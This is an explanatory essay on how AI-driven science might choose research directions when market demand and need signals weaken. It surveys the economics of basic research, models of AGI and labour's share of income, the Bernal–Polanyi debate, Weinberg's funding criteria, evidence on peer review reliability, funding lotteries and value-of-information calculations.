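# How AI-driven science should choose research directions without market or need-based signals

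## What tells science what to work on today, and how could those signals fail?

Research prioritisation means choosing which questions to study and how much money, equipment and skilled labour to give each one. Companies, governments, charities and individual scientists all do it, and they judge the likely worth of a result differently. A company looks at what customers would pay, while a government may look at what its citizens lack. Researchers also go by what seems important or interesting to them and their colleagues, which is harder to write down.

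AI gives this old problem a new form. An autonomous research system is an AI system that chooses questions, runs studies and interprets results with little or no human direction. It needs a prioritisation rule, which is a stated procedure for ranking possible studies or dividing resources among them. The obvious rules use prices or unmet needs as inputs, but economists and AI researchers have described futures in which those inputs would carry much less information than they do now. That loss is hypothetical for the economy as a whole. It has already partly happened in basic science, which is research without a specific application in mind, because theorems, for example, are rarely sold and few people could name a need that one would meet.

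### A company, a ministry and a mathematician

A drug company might have two candidate projects (the numbers here are invented). One is a cream for a mild skin complaint that bothers ten million people in rich countries, each of whom would pay $200 a year for it. The other is a treatment for a parasitic infection among twenty million people who could each afford $2 a year. The cream would bring in $2 billion a year and the treatment $40 million, so a company that has to earn back its costs picks the cream. In *The Economics of Invention*, Nelson (1959) reviewed what economists then knew and stressed that perceived profit opportunities strongly motivate invention, and that demand and cost play the major roles. In this account, scientific knowledge matters largely because it makes some inventions cheaper to attempt.

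A health ministry choosing between the same two projects would probably count years of healthy life lost. Suppose the skin complaint causes the loss of 10,000 such years annually and the parasitic infection two million. The ministry would then favor treating the infection by a factor of 200, whereas the company favored the cream by a factor of 50.

Neither calculation helps a pure mathematician. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had felt drawn to the problem since his student days, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Such curiosity has reasons behind it. In an interview quoted in Williams' *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s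 most famous problem* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao explained that his colleagues prize the problem partly because they expect a proof to require a new type of mathematics, or a new link between areas that had none. But nobody has a general account of what makes a question attractive to scientists. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) describe interest as one of the main drivers of research direction, but report that they still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting, even with research group leaders' ratings of more than four thousand ideas.

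### Demand, need and value

The company in the example follows a demand signal, which is information about value that comes from what people are willing and able to pay for. Because demand depends on ability to pay, a patient with the parasite and $2 has a serious need but creates almost no demand, while the buyers of the cream create plenty of demand without needing it much. The ministry follows a need signal, which is information about value that comes from a measurable lack.

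The value of research is how much better things go because somebody did it, including for people who simply wanted to understand. Demand and need are both stand-ins for value, and they fail in different ways. Demand gives more weight to people with more money. Need measures the size of a problem but not whether any available study would reduce it, so a ministry could spend heavily on the worst disease on its list and learn nothing because there was no promising experiment to fund. Some research also has great value that neither signal could have identified beforehand. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) dates the use of lasers in printers to 1969, in bar code scanners to 1974 and in eye surgery to 1987. Short-sighted people had a need all along, but nothing about it indicated that research on light sources would help.

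### Why markets underpay for basic research

The demand signal is weakest where research is most general. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gave what became the standard explanation. Once somebody has a piece of knowledge, sharing it with one more user costs almost nothing, so the efficient price is about zero. At that price, no firm recovers the cost of discovering it. A patent permits a higher price, but then some people who could have used the knowledge go without it.

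Patents also can't make everyone who benefits from a discovery pay for it. Arrow gives the example of a metal found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. The discoverer might be able to charge everyone who uses the metal for that purpose. But a second inventor who hears of the result and starts testing chemically related metals is also using the discovery, and no workable patent law could charge that inventor for it.

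A buyer cannot tell what information is worth before having it, and after having it no longer needs to pay. Partly for this reason, and partly because research is risky, Arrow expected a market economy to invest too little in research. He expected the worst shortfall in basic research, because other researchers are the main users of its results. Economists call such results a public good because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and the supplier cannot easily exclude people who do not pay. Arrow thought that governments or other bodies outside the profit-and-loss system would have to finance such research, which leaves them to choose what to fund without prices to guide them.

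Akcigit and colleagues estimated the shortfall using a model of an economy with basic and applied research, private firms and public laboratories, fitted to 13,708 yearly records of French firms from 2000 to 2006. They estimate that firms fail to take into account 68% of the benefits that their basic research brings to other industries, and that the resulting misallocation costs the equivalent of 4.6 percentage points of consumption. In the model, an ideal planner would not spend much more on research in total than the market does, but would spend more of it on basic research and less on applied. The best policy they found would subsidise basic research by 49% and applied research by 11%. These figures depend on the model being right, but they suggest that a society can spend roughly the right amount on research and still work on the wrong questions.

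Whoever pays for basic research can sometimes capture its benefits, contrary to what the argument assumes. DuPont let the chemist Wallace Carothers explore a new field of chemistry with no practical objective because it expected almost any breakthrough there to be worth something to a firm of its kind, and the work led to nylon. Akcigit and colleagues find the same pattern in France, where firms active in more industries devote a larger share of their research to basic work. Critics of public funding also dispute the history. The Cato Institute (2020) traced British and American government support for research to war. That may well be right, but it doesn't affect Arrow's reasoning about prices. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reviewed serious theoretical objections to public support and still presumed that markets alone devote too few resources to knowledge.

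Richard Nelson, one of the argument's founders, later raised a doubt about it. He had made a similar case in 1959, three years before Arrow. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) wrote that he had then been "partly captive" to the idea that basic researchers work with little awareness of applications. His own study of the transistor changed his mind. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories had built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley went back to the physics to understand why, and his work eventually earned him a Nobel Prize. Nelson added that by far the largest part of modern research, including research at universities, is in fields such as oncology or materials science, which are aimed at a class of practical problems.

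If he is right, science still has direction even when the market fails to pay for it. A cancer biologist who will never sell a result still knows which disease the work is for. Market and need-based signals are both faint in pure mathematics and parts of physics, so these fields are much closer to the hypothetical case.

### An economy in which people's spending counts for less

Outside basic science, demand carries information about what people want because people earn money and spend it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that in the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Both shares have been steady, but AI could change them.

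The clearest model of how comes from the economist Pascual Restrepo. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as knowing how to turn raw computing capacity ("compute") into every kind of useful work. For each kind of work, he writes the amount that gets done as

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the compute that the economy assigns to the task, and α is the compute it takes to replace one unit of labour. He then assumes that α is finite for all work and that total compute grows without bound. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that output cannot keep growing unless that work grows too; energy and science are among his examples. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay as it is while everything else expands. A fixed number of people cannot keep pace with growing compute, so the economy ends up automating every bottleneck.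 In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's total compute, H is the compute needed to replace all human work, and A converts compute into output. Workers' share of income is H/(Q + H). Since Q grows and H hardly does, the share falls towards zero.

Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, that all existing computers together perform 10²¹, and that the long-run ceiling is perhaps 10⁵⁴. Ten billion people at the top of the range would perform 10²⁸, a tiny fraction of that ceiling. But existing computers match only a thousand to a million brains, so the economy is still far from the limit that the model describes.

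Workers could receive a tiny share of income without having low wages. A group of workers could in principle withdraw from the AGI economy and produce as people did before it, so in an efficient economy their total pay should not fall below what they earned then. But most income goes to the owners of compute, so most demand signals come from them. A drug company could still look at prices, but those prices would mainly reflect what people who own data centres want.

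Kulveit and colleagues go further, arguing that markets and governments serve people fairly well today largely because both depend on people for work, taxes and cooperation. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence disappears, along with much of the pressure to produce what people want. In the milder version of their scenario, people stay rich or get richer, but their share of economic influence shrinks and almost all activity comes to serve AI operations, plausibly including research on AI itself. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and ordinary people struggle to afford necessities.

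Restrepo and Kulveit's group disagree about that harsher version because of one assumption. Restrepo's guarantee on wages holds if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. He concedes that it fails if other finite resources matter too, because the workers who withdrew would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. He expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and argues that wages and rents combined would still rise. But workers who own no land would not receive the rents, so their incomes could fall even if the total rose.

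The premise of full automation is also open to question. Restrepo supposes that enough compute can make up for any missing human touch, even in a therapist. If people insist on a human therapist at any price, α for that work is infinite and the cap on the therapist's wage disappears. For research, the most important doubt concerns ownership. People without wages could still spend, as pensioners already do, if they held shares in compute or received a universal income. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource and spreading its returns broadly. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such schemes could keep people prosperous, but argue that growing economic power will also bring political influence, which makes the schemes hard to keep.

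So the fall in labour's share follows from the premises. Whether spending would then stop reflecting what most people want depends on property and taxation, which a growth model cannot settle. People would still have needs in all of these scenarios. As long as a ministry still had reasons to care, it could keep counting lost years of healthy life, and there might be more to count.

### If needs run out

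Abundance could lead to the same difficulty. If AI-run industry and medicine became so productive that nearly everyone had food, shelter, energy and good health, the need signal would fade first. With few diseases left, each doing little harm, disease burden would no longer help much in choosing between studies. This assumes that material needs have a limit and that the abundance reaches everyone, and the ownership problem above calls the second assumption into question.

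The usual reply is that people's wants do not run out. Living standards in rich countries are roughly twenty times what they were before the industrial revolution, and people there still buy things. Even a very cheap good has a price. *The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (Callaghan, 2025), a speculative paper, predicts that once ideas cost almost nothing, fitting them to people's expanding needs will become the scarce part of innovation.

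The reply seems right about demand, and people ceasing to want anything is the least likely of the failures described here. It is less convincing about need. Someone who has enough to eat and wants a better restaurant still signals demand, but a ministry would not record an unmet need. Wants for better versions of familiar goods also give little guidance on research whose uses nobody has thought of yet.

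### What AI systems can do in late 2026

None of this describes the present economy, but AI has quickly gained the research ability that makes the question practical, above all in mathematics. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. The model showed that they can. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), the effort took 10,000 AI agents and 88 hours. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. Williams reported that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20, written as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians announced a day later that several checking programs had confirmed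 it. In physics, Krenn's programs have designed experiments that no human physicist could find, and laboratories have carried out many of them.

People still picked the questions in the famous cases. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that staff heard rumours on September 1 that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and decided to try their new model on all the open ones and a few others. They chose the topic out of rivalry, because they had a ready-made list from 2000, and because they wanted to test a model. Alpöge chose his because it had interested him since he was a student.

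Demand also still determines where most of the money goes. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, and investors pay for data centres because they expect customers. Sending 10,000 agents to work on a prize problem was only a partial exception, since the run also tested a model in development.

### What stays scarce

Even a system that can produce 706 results in one release has to choose what to work on, partly because people have limited time to read and understand the results. Alpöge tried to turn his proof into something a person could follow, but the attempt passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mathematicians similarly told Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, that they were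 not learning much from the Navier–Stokes solution. Engineers may wait years for any use of it, if one ever comes, as Kovac reported in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* Tao and others prized the Riemann problem for the new mathematics it might produce. That mathematics may be somewhere in those 17 million lines, but people have to find it before they can use it. Even a single machine-designed physics experiment usually takes weeks to understand, according to Krenn and Champion.

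Physical research has limits that faster thinking does not remove. A telescope points at one patch of sky at a time. Testing whether a drug prevents strokes over five years takes five years, and most of the patients in the trial cannot join another during that time.

Compute stays scarce too, even in Restrepo's economy, where it grows without end, because an hour of it that goes to science is an hour lost to production. He derives the share that science should get in the long run:

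λ = g / (βρ + (1 + β)γg)

In this formula, g is the growth rate of compute, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and γ is higher when people are less willing to put off consumption. With illustrative values of 20% a year for g, 2 for β, 1 for γ and 2% for ρ, science gets about 31% of all compute. If ρ is 10% instead, it gets 25%. The model includes different kinds of scientific work but doesn't separate them by subject, because all of the work raises a single level of technology. A planner who knew every value in the formula could therefore work out how much compute to give science, but not how to divide it between research on the parasite and research on the primes.

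## How do public funders choose when there is no price to go by?

Every year, governments that fund research face the same problem as Restrepo's planner. They receive more good proposals than they can afford, and nobody will buy most of the results. They have tried several ways of choosing, and researchers have tested some of them.

### Bernal and Polanyi

In the late 1930s British scientists began to argue about whether anyone should direct research. The crystallographer John Desmond Bernal, a Marxist, thought someone should. In *The Social Function of Science*, Bernal (1938) wrote that starvation, disease, slavery and war continued only because of outdated political and economic systems. He wanted a well-funded scientific drive against the evils that still seemed beyond remedy, including many diseases. In his scheme need would replace demand as the guide to research, but he wanted science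 to work out which desires were real rather than take needs as given. He complained that science had accepted the "crude desires of a pre-scientific age".

The chemist Michael Polanyi was strongly affected by a visit to the Soviet Union in 1935. According to Fehér's *Science and Liberalism*, Polanyi began his polemic against Bernal when the essay's ideas appeared as a book in 1939. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) later explained his alternative with a jigsaw puzzle. Several helpers have to finish a giant puzzle as fast as possible. If each takes an equal share of the pieces and works alone, hardly any pieces will fit together. If each gets a copy of the whole set, the group does little better than its best member. The helpers speed up only when they work in sight of one another, so that whenever somebody fits a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible. Putting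 one person in charge of every move would slow the group to that person's pace.

Polanyi argued that scientists coordinate their work by reading one another's published results. He regarded the market as a special case of the same process, in which people respond to prices instead of publications. If he is right, scientists can have a useful signal for choosing research without prices or a list of needs. In his account, each scientist looks for a problem that is neither too easy nor too hard and judges its importance by professional standards. These cover a claim's plausibility, accuracy and reach, the intrinsic interest of its subject, and how much it would surprise colleagues.

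Scientists can judge the specialties next to their own, though none can judge the whole of science. Polanyi thought that these overlapping judgments form a common standard across science, from astronomy to medicine. A funder dividing money among fields could then compare the weakest work that each field still accepts for publication. If one field accepts much weaker work than another, it has too much money, and some of it should go where it would pay for better work.

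Polanyi called the aim of steering science towards public welfare "impossible and indeed nonsensical". In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of one. Within months the first atomic bomb exploded, which Polanyi counted as such a use. The story is good evidence that experts cannot foresee what a fundamental theory will be useful for, but it does little to discredit directed research, since the bomb came out of one of the most tightly directed research programmes in history. Polanyi made an exception for emergencies and excluded the work of industrial and government laboratories from his argument. If Nelson was right that most modern research aims at a class of practical problems, Polanyi's argument leaves out a great deal of research.

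Polanyi had also taken part in an attempt at planning. In 1945 the committee that funded British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped write the chemistry list, which he found vague and trivial, and a year later the universities almost entirely ignored the results. He concluded that a central authority can do little better than support the ablest scientists, whatever they work on. Manchester had filled its chair of physics this way, appointing in turn specialists in spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays. A single committee that could only give advice is weak evidence for such a general conclusion.

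The two men agreed on more than this suggests. Neither wanted an official to tell each scientist what to do next. Bernal wrote that in science "Not orders, but advice, determine action", and he expected discoveries to be unpredictable. They disagreed about whether purposes from outside science should determine which fields grow. Bernal thought they should, and his position also requires somebody to speak for the public.

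### Weinberg's criteria

By the 1960s the American government was paying for so much research that it had to consider how to choose what to fund. Alvin Weinberg, who directed the government-funded Oak Ridge National Laboratory, predicted in *Criteria for scientific choice* (1964) that scientists would eventually ask for more than society could give, and that governments would have to choose between fields as different as high-energy physics and oceanography.

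Weinberg divided his criteria into internal and external ones, which Physics Today's *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities* later listed. The internal criteria are whether a field is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent. The external criteria concern what the field contributes beyond itself. Technological merit depends on whether the technology it could lead to is worth having, social merit on what it does for human welfare, and scientific merit on how much it helps and illuminates the sciences around it. He gave the external criteria more weight.

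Weinberg's most disputed verdict was on high-energy physics, which uses large accelerators to study particles smaller than an atomic nucleus. The notes *Criteria for scientific choice I II* reproduce the passage. The field did very well on his internal criteria because it employed the best people, who had endless interesting things to do and knew how to do them. It did badly on the external criteria because he knew of few discoveries there that mattered much to other sciences, and he judged its bearing on welfare and technology "essentially nil". He would not have minded if the field had been cheap, but it used up brilliant people who could have worked on something else. He gave molecular biology an A+ for scientific merit and wanted it to have as much public money as it could absorb.

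Victor Weisskopf, who ran the European particle physics laboratory CERN, accepted all three external criteria but reached the opposite conclusion from Weinberg about the scientific merit of particle physics. *Two Open Letters* (1964) records their exchange. Weisskopf argued that protons and neutrons make up all ordinary matter, so a science of their structure could hardly be remote from the other sciences. He added that relativity had made little practical difference to most research, yet nobody thought it marginal. Weinberg replied that the lack of a theory of the atom, which quantum mechanics provided, was holding up all of physical science in 1926, whereas hardly any field in 1964 was waiting for results from the accelerators.

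Weinberg's answer lets a funder test a field by asking which other fields are stuck until it makes progress, a question that requires neither a price nor a count of the sick. But two eminent physicists who used the same criteria still disagreed about the grade. Neither foresaw particle physics' largest practical benefit, the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented at CERN in 1989 so that physicists could share information. The invention had nothing to do with what anyone had learned about particles.

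In a sequel, Weinberg argued that applied research should compete for money with other ways of reaching the same goal. If a government has $200 million a year to slow population growth in India (his example, from the 1960s), it should weigh research on new contraceptives against handing out existing ones, not against research on the genetic code. Basic research would get a fixed percentage of what society spends on the applied fields it might help, so biology's budget would rise and fall with those of medicine and agriculture.

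### How far reviewers agree

Criteria for whole fields don't help an official choose among 200 immunology proposals. Most funders rely on peer review for that choice. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the world's medical research, about three scientists read each proposal and score it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). A panel then discusses the stronger ones.

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues replicated this process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement about quality in the scores or the written comments. An application's result seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

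That finding may reflect how similar the applications were. Researchers measure agreement by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, so a reliability of 0 means that the scores carry no information about which application is better. Pier's group estimated a reliability of 0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. But the NIH had funded all 25 applications, so they came from roughly the top 18% of submissions. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed that an estimate of zero is quite likely in such a sample even when reviewers do a reasonable job, because the applications differ so little. Reliability was above 0.6 in reviews that covered the full range of quality, for 72 applications at the American Institute of Biological Sciences and 2,076 at the NIH.

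Reviewers can separate good proposals from bad ones, but they are much less able to rank the good ones, which is what funders with little money need. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 proposals, half of which the NIH had turned down in the form the reviewers saw. Three reviewers reached a reliability of 0.2 on overall impact. Reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers for overall impact and 17 to 21 for the significance of the proposed research, which is the score closest to its value. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, possibly because papers and grants are easy to count.

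Adding reviewers helps because their individual errors partly cancel out. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, written between 2013 and 2024. A single review had a reliability between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application typically received raised this to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, would take between 8 and 14 reviewers per application, more than most funders could find.

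Training reviewers probably wouldn't help much. In the Norwegian data, consistently harsh or lenient reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest depended on the application or on how an individual reviewer read it. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed about 15% more than others, perhaps because their knowledge gave them more to disagree about. Disagreement was highest in the humanities and lowest in mathematics and the natural sciences, which is mildly encouraging for fields that have no market, although nearly all of the data for this comparison come from one funder.

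Panel discussion hides how much grant reviewers disagree. In slides for the NIH titled *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) reported agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. The reviewers had persuaded others on their own panel, but a different panel would have reached a different judgment.

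### Whether good scores lead to good research

Reviewers can disagree and still be right on average, so grant outcomes are a better test of their judgment. Among more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer papers, 19% fewer high-impact papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. The pattern held after economists controlled for the applicant's record and institution, which suggests that the scores reflected more than the applicant's reputation.

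*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall) reanalyzed the same data for only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20%, because the NIH now seldom funds anything below that. Within this group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in output. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant in the more cited half would have had a 58% chance of selection, compared with 50% from a coin toss. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

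Both analyses can be correct. Scores are informative across the whole range of applications but much less so among those near the top, where reviewers also disagree. Neither analysis shows what the rejected applicants would have done with the money. Citations measure what other scientists found useful or interesting, so they test Polanyi's standard and not Bernal's. At best, the figures show that some scientists can predict, to a small degree, what others will like.

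### Lotteries and long grants

If reviewers can't rank the best proposals, funders might as well choose among them at random. Fang and colleagues suggested that the NIH do this with the top 20%. In a partial lottery, as *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes it, reviewers reject weak projects without ranking the strong ones, and the funder then draws from the strong ones until the budget runs out. The Health Research Council of New Zealand introduced one in 2013 for unconventional projects, and was the first major government funder to do so, according to *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020). The British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation have since adopted lotteries too.

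*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that if every proposal above a threshold has equal odds, the draw may reject one proposal and fund another that is clearly worse. Swiss panels reduced this risk by drawing lots only between applications near the cutoff that they could not separate. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that they needed to do this for just 8 of 134 applications. Panel members who had been wary of the idea grew more comfortable with it.

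A lottery saves reviewers' time, and Forscher and colleagues mention simulations in which it speeds up discovery by funding projects that reviewers would have overlooked. It is harder to show that a lottery produces better research. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* sketches a trial at a British programme that evaluates medical treatments. One group of fundable proposals would go into a draw and another to the usual committee, and researchers would compare how many years of healthy life each group's projects gave patients. Even if the usual applicants agreed to take part, the trial would depend on a need signal, in this case the health benefit to patients. Without one, researchers could still run the lottery but would need another way to tell whether it had worked.

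A funder can also give able people more time and let them choose what to study. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, with similarly accomplished biologists on NIH grants. The institute funds people rather than projects, tolerates early failure and lets scientists change direction, while NIH grants came with set aims and shorter review cycles. The institute's scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into newer topics. But scientists were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and the institute's support was generous, so it's hard to say how much of the difference came from freedom rather than money.

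### Why funding should not simply follow the burden of disease

None of these methods determines how much money should go to cancer and how much to malaria. The most natural rule for a health funder is to spend in proportion to the harm each disease does. *The Relation between Funding by the National Institutes of Health and the Burden of Disease* (Gross, Anderson and Powe, 1999) examined how closely NIH spending on 29 conditions matched this rule. Funding had no relation to how many people had a disease. It did correlate with the years of healthy life lost (r = 0.62), which accounted for about 38% of the variation in funding. AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia got more than their burden would predict, while chronic lung disease and peptic ulcer got less.

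Peptic ulcer shows why the differences may not be mistakes. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren had found in the 1980s that a bacterium causes most ulcers, and doctors could cure those with antibiotics. People still suffered from ulcers in the 1990s, but another dollar would probably have done more good paying for antibiotics than for research. Weinberg wanted the same comparison for contraceptives.

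A simple model makes the general point. Suppose that the benefit of spending x on research into a disease is

B = a × D × ln(x)

where D is the burden and a is tractability, meaning how much of the burden gives way for a given percentage increase in funding. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns. The next dollar then brings a benefit of aD/x. If that figure is higher for one disease than for another, the funder can do more good by moving a dollar across, and should keep going until the two are equal. At that point spending on each disease is proportional to a × D. Spending in proportion to D alone is right only if every disease is equally tractable.

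In the earlier example, the parasitic infection caused the loss of 200 times as many healthy years as the skin complaint. If the skin complaint were 20 times as tractable, the best split would favor the parasite by 10 to 1, not 200 to 1. If nobody had any idea how to attack the parasite, the best budget for it might be close to nothing until somebody did. Polanyi's comparison of the weakest work in each field follows the same logic, with scientific merit in place of healthy years. Both rules depend on what the next grant would achieve, and a funder can't find that in a table of diseases because it depends on studies nobody has done yet.

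### What average returns leave out

Economists have estimated what research as a whole gives back to society, and the figures are high. Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, start with a short calculation. Suppose that society spends a share s of its output on research each year, and that this raises output permanently by a fraction g. At a discount rate r, a permanent gain of g is worth g/r today. Each dollar of research therefore returns

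g / (r × s)

With growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and research spending of 2.7% of output, the estimated benefit per dollar of research spending is about $13. Allowing for delays and for the other investment that growth requires lowers the estimate, but the researchers found it difficult to get below $4. Counting health benefits and gains to other countries can raise it above $20.

This is a strong argument for spending more on research, provided that research causes most of the growth. It doesn't help funders choose a subject, because the formula doesn't distinguish between subjects. An average of $5 could come from ten projects that each return $5, or from one that returns $50 and nine that return nothing. Even a separate average for each field would describe past projects, and the field with the best record may have used up its best ideas. The calculation also measures benefits mostly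 through output, which statisticians value at market prices. If prices came to reflect mainly what the owners of compute want, as Restrepo's model suggests they might, the estimated return would too.

### AI in grant review

The shortage of reviewers makes AI an obvious candidate for reviewing proposals, but funders have been cautious. Since 2023 the NIH has barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write critiques, largely to protect confidentiality. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain has piloted AI to screen biomedical proposals. Applicants took up AI faster than reviewers did. In July 2025 the NIH announced that it would not consider applications that AI had substantially developed, and that it would limit each principal investigator to six applications a year. It had received more than 40 from one person in a single round.

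Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has started paying developers of AI systems to have those systems do research. *Why we're exploring AI Scientists* (Rowstron, 2025) described a call for five or six organisations with working systems. Each had to bring two problems, one it was confident of solving and one it expected to struggle with, because ARIA wanted to find out where the systems fail. So the applicants chose the questions, and ARIA chose among their proposals partly for what it would learn about AI from the attempts.

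If a single review has a reliability of 0.18, a funder needs 14 of them to reach 0.75, assuming that reviewers make independent errors. A language model can write 14 reviews in a few minutes, but they would share that model's systematic errors, so their average could be very consistent and still wrong. Similarly, members of an NIH panel came to agree with one another but not with other panels. Using different models would help only to the extent that their errors differ.

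### Choosing after needs have faded

If need signals disappeared, spending by burden of disease would be the first method to fail. D, and therefore a × D, would be close to zero for every disease, so the model could no longer rank them. Weinberg's social merit would lose much of its meaning, and so would technological merit wherever nobody needed the technology. Under his fixed percentage for basic research, a society that had cured nearly everything would spend little on medicine and therefore little on biology, even though that is when it could most easily afford curiosity-driven research.

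His other criteria would still work. A funder could ask whether a field was ripe, whether the people or AI systems in it were able, and which other fields it was holding back. The last criterion is circular unless the funder has another way to judge worth, because helping a neighbouring science is valuable only if that science is worth pursuing. In 1964 funders could judge this partly by need. Without needs to go by, a funder would have to rely on something like Polanyi's intrinsic interest, and significance is already among the things reviewers find hardest to agree about.

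Peer review never used prices, so it could continue much as before, at least for screening out bad proposals. Long grants would also still work, because they let the grantee choose the question. Lotteries would need the least change, but their research directions would depend on who enters. An autonomous research system that could write 10,000 competent proposals in an afternoon would win most of the draws. The NIH's limit of six applications a year works because an applicant is one person, and it's not obvious what the equivalent would be for software that anyone can copy.

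Polanyi's mutual adjustment looks like the best fit for a world without prices or needs, but it works only if researchers can follow one another's results. AI systems may be able to do this easily. Human scientists mostly can't follow 17 million lines of Lean, or even Alpöge's attempt at a readable version, so they would have little basis for choosing what to work on next or for judging an AI system that made the choice.

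## Can the value of a study be calculated before it is done?

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. To calculate it for a proposed study, an analyst identifies a decision the result could inform and estimates how well that decision would turn out with and without the study. Grant reviewers, by contrast, can score a proposal without saying what anybody will do with the result. Robert Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa developed the mathematics at Harvard Business School around 1960. In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard argued that probabilities alone can't show how much an uncertainty matters, because that also depends on what is at stake. Health economists later tried the method on real research proposals.

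### A treatment that might do harm

Suppose that doctors can give patients an old treatment or a new one (the case is invented). The new one is better by 4 units of health with probability 0.6 and worse by 5 units with probability 0.4. A unit might be a week of healthy life. Compared with keeping the old treatment, adopting the new one today is worth

0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4

units per patient. Doctors who have to choose now should therefore adopt it, even though they have a 40% chance of making their patients worse off.

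Now suppose they could find out for certain which treatment is better before choosing. With probability 0.6 they would learn that the new one is better, adopt it and gain 4. Otherwise they would keep the old one and gain nothing. On average they would gain 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference between 2.4 and 0.4, or 2.0 units per patient. All of it comes from avoiding a loss of 5 in the 40% of cases where adopting the new treatment would have been a mistake.

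Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose that a trial identifies the better treatment 80% of the time, whichever one that is. The four possible combinations then have these probabilities:

| | Trial favors the new treatment | Trial favors the old treatment |
|---|---|---|
| New treatment is better (+4) | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| New treatment is worse (−5) | 0.08 | 0.32 |

If the trial favors the new treatment, doctors adopt it, which contributes 0.48 × 4 − 0.08 × 5 = 1.52 to the average. If it favors the old one, adopting the new treatment anyway would contribute 0.12 × 4 − 0.32 × 5 = −1.12, so doctors keep the old one, which contributes 0. The expected benefit is therefore 1.52 units per patient with the trial and 0.4 without it. The difference, 1.12, is the expected value of sample information (EVSI).

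The same reasoning works for any number of actions and possible facts:

EVPI = E[ maxₐ B(a, θ) ] − maxₐ E[ B(a, θ) ]

EVSI = E[ maxₐ E[ B(a, θ) | y ] ] − maxₐ E[ B(a, θ) ]

Here B(a, θ) is the benefit of action a when the unknown facts are θ, and y is the result of the study. E means averaging over whatever is still uncertain, and maxₐ means picking the best action. The last term in both formulas is the value of deciding now. These definitions imply that no study can be worth more than perfect information, as Kamatsuka and Yoshida (2026) note in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method*.

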